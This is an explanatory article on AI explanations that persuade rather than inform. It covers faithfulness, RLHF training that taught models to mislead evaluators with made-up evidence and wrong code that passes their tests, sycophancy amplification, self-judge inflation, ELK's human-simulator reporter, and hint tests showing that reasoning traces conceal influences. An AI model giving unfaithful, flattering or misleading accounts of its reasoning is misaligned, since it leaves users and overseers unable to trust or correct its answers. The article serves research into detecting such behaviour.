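# AI-generated explanations that persuade humans rather than inform them

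## What is the difference between informing and persuading?

People often use an AI system's explanation to decide whether to accept its answer. An explanation can inform them by making right answers easier to tell from wrong ones, or it can merely persuade them by making them more likely to accept the answer, right or wrong. Researchers have worried about this difference for about a decade, and the worry grows as AI systems answer questions that their users could not work out for themselves.

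*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's own model, for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. Sometimes Claude gave an answer anyway, along with an account of the calculation. Using tools that follow the computation inside the model, the researchers found no trace of that calculation, though the tools capture only a fraction of the computation and could have missed it. A user who cannot work out the cosine cannot check the answer. A clear explanation may persuade them to trust the answer, even though the calculation it describes apparently played no part in producing it.

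Claude is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to write text of its own. Many such models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, while working towards an answer. A post-hoc explanation comes later, when someone asks the model why it chose its answer. Sarkar (2024) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the model produces this explanation by running again, as it does for any other output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that the information that accounts for the answer may well exist inside the model, but nothing guarantees that the second run uses it. The model could build a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

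Developers also commonly train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs people rate highly. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) count RLHF among the reasons models' explanations sound so coherent and human.

### Faithful and plausible

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which surveyed research on explaining the decisions of language-processing systems and criticized many papers for conflating two criteria. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, if engineers train a separate program on human-written explanations to produce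 a similar sentence for each of a model's decisions, the sentences will probably read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because of the legal consequences. If the explanation were faithful but strange (for example, if it showed that the prediction depended on the defendant's postcode), the judge would notice and the defense could challenge it. If it were unfaithful and absurd, nobody would rely on it. But if the explanation cites earlier convictions when the prediction actually depended on the postcode, the judge has a seemingly good reason to trust it, and the defense spends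 the hearing arguing about convictions that did not affect the prediction.

No explanation is perfectly faithful, because anything short enough to read leaves out most of what happened in the model and will not match it for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. This allows for faithful simplifications, which omit detail but keep the reasons the answer depends on. If the court's model weighed forty factors and three of them settled the outcome, an explanation naming those three would qualify. Deciding what to keep is much harder when the reader could not have followed the full reasoning.

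Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had drawn the distinction differently, calling an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that match to suit the reader. By this standard, cutting a decision tree (a branching series of questions) from forty levels to ten so that a person can understand it counts as persuasion. That seems too broad, since the ten levels may still contain the real reasons for nearly every decision. But Herman's practical suggestion to produce the full description first and adapt it to the reader in a separate step still holds, because it lets anyone see what the adaptation left out or changed.

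A rationalization is a justification built to fit an answer that was reached in some other way. It need not be short or leave anything out. In *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed four conditions for it. A person believes something, tries to justify the belief explicitly, comes to accept the justification as the grounds for the belief, and holds the belief because of causes very different from those grounds. The first three conditions require someone with beliefs, and whether a language model has any is a separate dispute. The fourth applies easily to an AI's answers.

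Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Bottom Line* illustrates the difference with two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various unreliable signs suggest which one it is. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then lists above it only the signs that favor B. A curious inquirer first lists all the signs for both boxes, and only then writes at the bottom that B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. The two pages might look similar, but the inquirer would have reached a different conclusion if the signs had been different. The arguer would still have argued for box B, unless the owner of box A had paid more.

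*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach, to check someone's understanding, to assign blame, or to justify and persuade. Someone who asks an AI to explain a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded of it, even when the decision is right, so an explainer that aims at plausibility is pursuing a goal its audience doesn't have.

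Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is supposed to show the word behind each decision. One review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, and its writer is "disappointed" only that the film was so short. The system wrongly marks the review as negative because the word "Iran" went with negative reviews in the data it learned from. But one part of the system has learned to pick the words people would give as reasons, and people would avoid citing the country, so it shows "disappointed" instead. The user sees what looks like an innocent mistake over an ambiguous word. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference between what happened and what the user sees to the difference between a lie and a mistake.

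Taken literally, their claim goes a bit far, because researchers routinely rate texts for plausibility by asking people how convincing they are. But the ratings depend on who is reading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis explained in technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. And no rating of the text alone could show whether a clever arguer or a curious inquirer wrote it.

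### The answer, the reasons and the process

An AI-generated explanation can fail in three ways. Its answer may be false, its reasons may not support the answer, or its account of how the AI reached the answer may be inaccurate. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

Suppose an AI labels a mole harmless because it is symmetrical, evenly colored and has not changed in years. These are good reasons, and they are the ones that actually led to the label, but the mole turns out to be a melanoma. The explanation was still accurate and reasonable even though the answer was wrong. This can happen whenever reasons make a conclusion likely without proving it.

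An AI's reasons can be bad even when its answer is correct and it describes those reasons accurately. Suppose an AI simplifies the fraction 16/64 by striking out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom. It gets the correct answer, 1/4, and then accurately describes what it did. But the method is invalid, because it would also turn 12/24, which equals 1/2, into 1/4.

The third failure is the easiest to miss because the explanation describes a valid method, just not the one the model used. Anthropic studied how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths inside the model. One estimates the rough size of the sum and the other works out the last digit exactly, and together they give the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got there, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's guess is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people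 wrote, but had to learn to do sums without any such guide.

Whether that failure does any harm depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs only the sum loses nothing, because carrying the 1 proves that the answer is 95 no matter how the model found it. But someone who wants to know whether the model will add correctly next time has learned about a procedure it does not use. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The second claim looks too strong when the reader can follow every step of the argument, as with the sum. It is much more convincing when the reader has to take some of the steps on trust, which is also when an AI's help is worth most. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models' plausible explanations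 may be unrelated to the computation behind a decision. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

An explanation can also help its reader while being wholly unfaithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that supposedly highlights the parts of a text a model relied on, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people's opinions of an explanation are not evidence either, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not have needed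 one.

### Measuring the two effects

An explanation informs users if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and persuades them if it makes them more likely to accept the answer. The same explanation can do both, but the two effects can be calculated separately from users' decisions.

In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 200 questions, 100 of them correctly. A judge decides whether to accept each answer without knowing which are correct. With no explanations, the judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones. With explanations that are merely persuasive, the judge accepts 75 correct answers and 57 wrong ones. With informative explanations, the judge accepts 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

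The most natural measure is how often the answers the judge accepts are right. With no explanation, the judge accepted 100 answers, of which 60 were right (60%). The persuasive explanation led the judge to accept more answers, but a slightly smaller share of them were right, 75 of 132 (about 57%). With the informative explanation, the judge accepted 100 answers, of which 80 were right (80%).

Those percentages depend on how often the AI was right, not only on the judge. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how well an observer distinguishes signal from noise, avoids this problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people who look for faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Beyond AI advice* to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice.

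In this theory, each answer strikes the judge as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but not always, so the impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory assumes to be equally wide. The judge sets a threshold and accepts any answer more convincing than that. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The acceptance criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. At zero the judge leans neither way, a negative c means the judge tends to accept answers, and a positive c means the judge tends to reject them.

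Both numbers come from the two acceptance rates. A function called z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Then

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

With no explanation, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51, and c is zero because the two values cancel. For the persuasive explanation, z(0.75) = 0.674 and z(0.57) = 0.176, so d′ is their difference, 0.50, and c is half their sum with the sign reversed, −0.43. For the informative explanation, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.20) = −0.842, so d′ is 1.68 and c is again zero.

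| Explanation | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Chance an accepted answer is right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Merely persuasive | 75 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Informative | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

The persuasive explanation barely changed the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it made the judge more likely to accept both. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, rose from 40% to 57%. The informative explanation halved the false-positive rate.

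An experimenter who looks only at how many decisions the judge gets right can miss this difference. Suppose the same judge sees 1,000 answers from a better AI, 900 of them correct. With no explanation, the judge accepts 540 right answers and rejects 60 wrong ones, making 600 good decisions. With the merely persuasive explanation, the judge accepts 675 right answers and rejects 43 wrong ones, making 718 good decisions, despite being no better at spotting errors. The informative explanation raises the total to 800. Berger and colleagues found the same effect in their model, where taking more of the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. They counted only cases where the person's first opinion differed from the AI's, so their figures are not directly comparable with these. In the four of their datasets where the AI also explained itself, the explanations produced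 no consistent shift in either number.

Good evidence should persuade people, so persuasion is not a fault in itself. In the invented case, the informative explanation persuaded the judge to accept 20 right answers that the judge had been rejecting. Yudkowsky also warned against using his story of the boxes to dismiss unwelcome arguments. His example was that if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

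How much a true statement tells a listener can nonetheless depend on why the speaker chose it. The companion essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased two-to-one toward heads or two-to-one toward tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing the results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, which makes them 8 to 1. If the speaker was reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails, even though the report is the same and true in both cases. Similarly, every step of an AI's explanation may be correct, but how strongly the steps support its conclusion still depends on how the model chose them.

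## Why would an AI learn to explain persuasively instead of accurately?

Training usually gives a model's whole output a single score, so the model learns to write explanations that help raise that score. An explanation's accuracy matters only if it affects the score.

### Correctness, approval and the training reward

In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correctness, human approval and training reward. Correctness is what the developers want, such as a right answer or a working program. Human approval, which is what they can usually measure, is whether a person with limited time judges the output to be right. The training reward is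 the reward model's score, which stands in for approval because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much.

Before training, the three tend to rise and fall together, since answers that look better are often more accurate. Training then pushes the model towards high scores, which it can reach either by getting more answers right or by making its answers look more right. If a question is beyond the model, this training teaches it little about the subject, so most of the gain has to come from appearances, such as sounding confident or leaving out doubts. Any feature that the reward model overrates becomes more common. Training on the score therefore makes it a worse guide to correctness, because the score keeps rising while correctness stalls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it.

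Exploiting a flawed measure sometimes does little harm. One earlier model learned to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality by writing barely readable summaries, which anyone would reject. But a reward model trained on people's ratings also learns their weaknesses. People in a hurry rely on shortcuts, miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering. A trick that works on the reward model may therefore work on people too.

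None of the three quantities measures faithfulness. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) points out that a model rewarded only for its final answers has no incentive to reason coherently, so it may find the answer by a shortcut and make up a justification afterwards. Xu also argues mathematically that tiny errors in the reward can have large effects. If an accurate explanation and a misleading one earn almost the same reward, training that only maximizes reward will settle on whichever scores higher, so a slight change in the reward can switch the model abruptly from one to the other. Rewarding some variety in the outputs makes the switch gradual, but it also makes the model's behavior more random.

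Training can reinforce persuasive wording simply because it scored well, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Hoverflies came to look like wasps in a similar way, because birds left the more wasplike ones alone. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, notes that people can tell real citations from invented ones only by checking them, and that developers usually skip this expensive step when they collect ratings. Strategic deception would take more than this, because the model would have to represent the difference between what it believes and what it reports, and act on it.

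### How training amplifies a bias

The mathematics is clearest for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's view even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a standard description of RLHF, in which developers maximize the reward but penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original behavior. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

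Suppose a user states a false belief. Some of the model's possible responses agree with it and the others correct it. Let p be the share that agree before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses, m₀ the average over the correcting ones, and Z the average over all of them. Then

change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

If 30% of responses agree with the mistake at first, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting it earns 0, the share that agree rises to 54% when β is 1, 76% when β is 2 and 90% when β is 3. If the model almost never agreed at first, there is little to amplify.

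The type of response with the higher average reward doesn't always become more common. In another invented case, correcting responses always get a reward of 1, while agreeing ones usually get 0 but get 5 one time in ten, perhaps because a few are exceptionally charming. Agreeing responses average only 0.5, and gentle training (β = 0.1) slightly lowers their share, from 30% to 29%. Stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 71%, because the exponential then gives the rare high scores much more weight. Developers who checked for sycophancy early in training would have seen it decrease.

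The same thing can happen without training. If developers have a model write several responses and show the user only the one with the highest reward, a bias in the reward affects which one the user sees. In the first example, the chance that at least one response agrees with the user would be 76% with four responses and more than 99% with sixteen.

The bias comes from the raters. Reward models commonly learn from pairs of responses, using a formula in which the log-odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if this formula fits people's preferences, the reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing response, over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, are positive. The reward can therefore favor correction even when agreement wins most of the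 comparisons. For example, if an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth 99% of the time, the average is slightly negative.

Raters might favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Collecting opinions from both sides of an issue wouldn't remove this bias, which is toward whatever each user thinks. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses, but they haven't tested this.

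Researchers have tested whether publicly available reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring response made sycophancy more common as the number of responses to choose from grew. On the rest, which were the majority, it made sycophancy less common.

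Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its original level. In the first example the penalty would be 1, which cancels the bonus for agreeing. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they acknowledge that training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

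### What happened when people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues provided the first direct evidence that RLHF can make a model better at misleading real people. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. They cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each for checking a solution. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns).

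For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set.

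They then hired 35 people with reading experience and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The evaluators had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

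| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case while correctness barely improved. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY (with the first reward) and by 18.3 points on APPS. Wen and colleagues calculated these increases only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Overall approval there rose by only 6 points, even though approval of wrong answers rose by 24, so approval of right answers can have risen only a little, if at all. This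 suggests that the evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept both.

The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

According to the evaluators' comments, both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained version's was convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with a string of economic statistics, which persuaded the evaluator. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained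 model stuck to its answer and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their own tests.

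As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers, which removed much of the persuasion. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than before. On the reading task, evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and often chose "unsure", because the reward depended only on the answer and did nothing to improve the argument.

One method for detecting deceptive models reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. That model may still have an internal sign of the problem, since the detector may not transfer to a different kind of model.

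In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported major bugs in the code, which they believe made the training unrealistic and highly prone to this kind of exploitation. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but question whether this experiment demonstrated it.

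Another reason for caution is that the original paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the answer options as inputs for the reading task, but not the passage. If the reward model did score arguments without the passage, it couldn't have told real quotations from invented ones, and training would have favored invention much more than it otherwise might.

The experiment shows that fluent arguments for wrong answers can convince paid evaluators who are trying to be right, but it is much less clear how often ordinary RLHF produces such arguments. Wen and colleagues also tested only two kinds of task, and they didn't compare evaluators of different ability or vary the time limits.

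### When the judge is a model

Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of human raters, and sometimes a model even judges its own answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested self-judging on grade-school math problems with some of the smaller Qwen3 models. The model wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the solution. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A separate check compared the final answers with the real solutions but was not used in training.

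After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct had stayed at about 0.20.

Zhou calls the difference between these two shares the judge–truth gap. The judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, so

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

where the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives

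gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of right ones. The judge's acceptance rate therefore exceeded accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. Training raised the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to about 91% and left accuracy almost unchanged, so the gap grew to about 0.74 on average over three runs.

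The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are right cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, because a judge can at most accept every answer. The risk is therefore greater where the model is often wrong. When Zhou let the model reason at length before answering, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. On a set of factual questions where the model was right 89% of the time, the gap was slightly negative, because the judge accepted fewer answers than were right.

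Accuracy in the main experiment was artificially low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first. Today's leading models would get nearly all of these problems right, but they are still often wrong on problems at the edge of their ability, where people also find it hardest to check their answers.

Zhou tested whether the wrong answers had become more convincing by showing answers from before and after training to a judge that hadn't changed. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the real solutions instead, the judge's pass rate didn't inflate, so the problem came from rewarding the judge's approval and not from the training method in general.

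Using several judges helps only if some of them reject answers for a different reason than the others. Zhou had models from two other families, Llama and Gemma, assess the same answers, and both accepted more of the wrong ones after training than before. Even in the most favorable run, a panel that required all three judges to accept an answer passed 55% of the wrong ones. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have passed about 47%, which is also poor. Zhou's explanation is that all three respond to how plausible an answer looks, and training makes wrong answers look more plausible to all of them.

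Training the model against the panel raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. For a larger judge that had played no part in the training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but making it write down its own answer first worked much better.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. These experiments also used small models and AI judges, so they don't show how much people would have been fooled.

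### Why a perfect judge in training may not be enough

In both experiments, the judges made mistakes during training. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what could go wrong even if the judges made none.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many plans, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. The AI can predict that video only if its calculations account for the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" about the theft.

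The natural solution is to add a component, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers could train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But this training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the AI's own calculations and puts them into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, so they receive the same training reward. When a thief fools the camera completely, the translator reports the theft and the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people make even one mistake in the training answers, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

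A human simulator would also be a very persuasive explainer, since its answers would match what people would believe anyway.

Christiano and colleagues first looked for training examples that would separate a reporter that answers accurately from one that imitates a human watching the video. One person could tamper with the vault and label what happened, while another tried to work it out from the video. A reporter that imitated the second person would then repeat that person's mistakes. But a reporter could instead imitate an ideal watcher who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would fail only on tricks that rely on knowledge no person has.

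AI assistants could help people understand more, but training a network to predict something may be much easier than teaching people why it happens, so the AI could still know more than they do. People could also try to adopt the AI's picture of the world, but it might contain nothing they recognize as a diamond, and then they couldn't use it to label anything.

The other approach is to penalize the simulator for how it works. For each penalty they proposed, Christiano and colleagues described a case in which it might fail.

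| What to penalize | Why this might favor the translator | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary | If the AI's picture of the world is complicated enough, the dictionary may be larger than the model of a person |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse what the AI has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training questions |
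| Relying on the finished prediction | The simulator needs the predicted video, which the AI works out last | Once a thief has disabled the camera, it is clear what people will believe, even before the thief decides whether to steal |
| Working with many different AIs | A translator fits only one AI, while a simulator works with any AI that predicts videos | The simulator could recognize the AI it belongs to and give nonsense answers with any other |
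| Inconsistency between similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | A reporter could learn to keep its stories consistent |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter could earn this reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

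Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one plausible way for it to fail. Their counterexamples don't show that any of these failures is likely. They thought the penalty on computing time was much more promising than their earlier ideas, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

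Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally proved part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the judge is always right in training but would make mistakes in some other situation, and training doesn't favor one model over another that performs equally well, training may produce a model that says what the judge would believe. If the judge makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the model can learn, every sufficiently capable model will end up doing this.

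The first result shows only that training may produce such a model, and real training favors some kinds of solution over others that perform equally well. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the model's behavior. It doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings, such as the penalties in the table, though nobody has yet shown that any of these is reliable.

### When persuasion is the goal

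In all of these cases persuasion is a side effect, but people can also ask for it directly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change British adults' views on political issues, then compared the participants' views with those of a control group. They told the models to use various techniques, including some from decades of psychology research. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford reports in *Language models are persuasive* that the most effective technique was to provide facts and evidence, and that whatever technique a model had been told to use, its conversations were more persuasive when they contained more information.

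Hackenburg and colleagues found that the more persuasive models also made less accurate claims. But the inaccuracy didn't seem to make them persuasive, and telling a model to persuade regardless of the truth didn't make it more effective. The researchers suggest the errors may be a side effect of other changes that make a model more persuasive. For example, a model that packs more claims into a conversation might run out of well-established ones.

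Stafford thinks this is good news. If models persuade people with evidence and arguments, they work the same way as any other persuasive speaker and have no special power over the mind. The effects were also modest. He expects people who hear one side's case to hear the other's as well, and he expects people to stop trusting models that often mislead them. He points out that books full of lies have existed for centuries and that societies have learned to deal with them.

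He is right that responding to evidence is better than responding to tricks. But if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, they may be no less persuasive either, so a model trying to persuade has little reason to avoid them. People in these conversations were moved by information they mostly had to take on trust, much like the invented statistics that convinced Wen and colleagues' evaluator.

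Whether people would learn to distrust such a model depends on how often they find out it was wrong. In an election, opponents and journalists look for false claims and publicize them. When hardly anyone but the AI can answer a question, there may be nobody to do that.

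## Do AI explanations report how the answer was reached?

AI explanations do not reliably report how the answer was reached. Models often leave out something that influenced their answer, although how often depends on the model, the kind of influence and how researchers count. Their explanations still contain some information about how they decide.

Researchers can't directly look up how a large model reached an answer, so they usually change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. They can also compare the explanation with what they find inside the model.

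| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint that points to one answer | The model followed the hint and left it out of the explanation | Whether it would mention influences that nobody planted |
| Change a fact in the question | The stated reason doesn't account for the model's decisions | Whether the model used that reason or another that gives the same answers |
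| Cut short or corrupt the reasoning trace | The model didn't need that text to reach its answer | Whether the trace mentions everything that mattered |
| Compare the explanation with the computation inside the model | The model appears to have used a different method | Whether the tools missed part of the computation |

### Planting a hint

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) describes the planted-hint test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. One question asked whether "LeBron James took a corner kick" was plausible, which it isn't, since he plays basketball. Sometimes the researchers first showed the model solved examples in which the answer was always option A. At other times they added that the user thought the answer was A but was curious to hear the model's view. The models often switched to the option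 the prompt favored, and their reasoning traces typically mentioned neither the pattern nor the user's opinion.

An AI's explanation can leave out a factor that changed its answer. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model judges whether the soccer player David Silva could plausibly take a throw-in. With the options in one order, it says yes, because throw-ins are common in soccer. With the options swapped, it says no, because throws are usually a job for goalkeepers or defenders. Neither explanation includes the order of the options, which was the only thing that changed.

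Researchers at Anthropic later tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint influenced the answer, the trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

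Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each hint, and all the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. The five text hints moved a model to that answer 10,276 times. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace depended on the hint. As a second method, Young searched the traces for telltale phrases and sent unclear traces to a panel of three other models.

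| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
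| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about hints from a professor. The phrase search counted a trace as faithful if it contained something like "the professor said", but a trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own conclusion. Across all cases, the rate of faithful traces was 69.7% by one method and 82.6% by the other. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns that when classifiers disagree this much, an apparent difference between models can come from the classifiers used. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that this is because the hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed since Anthropic's test.

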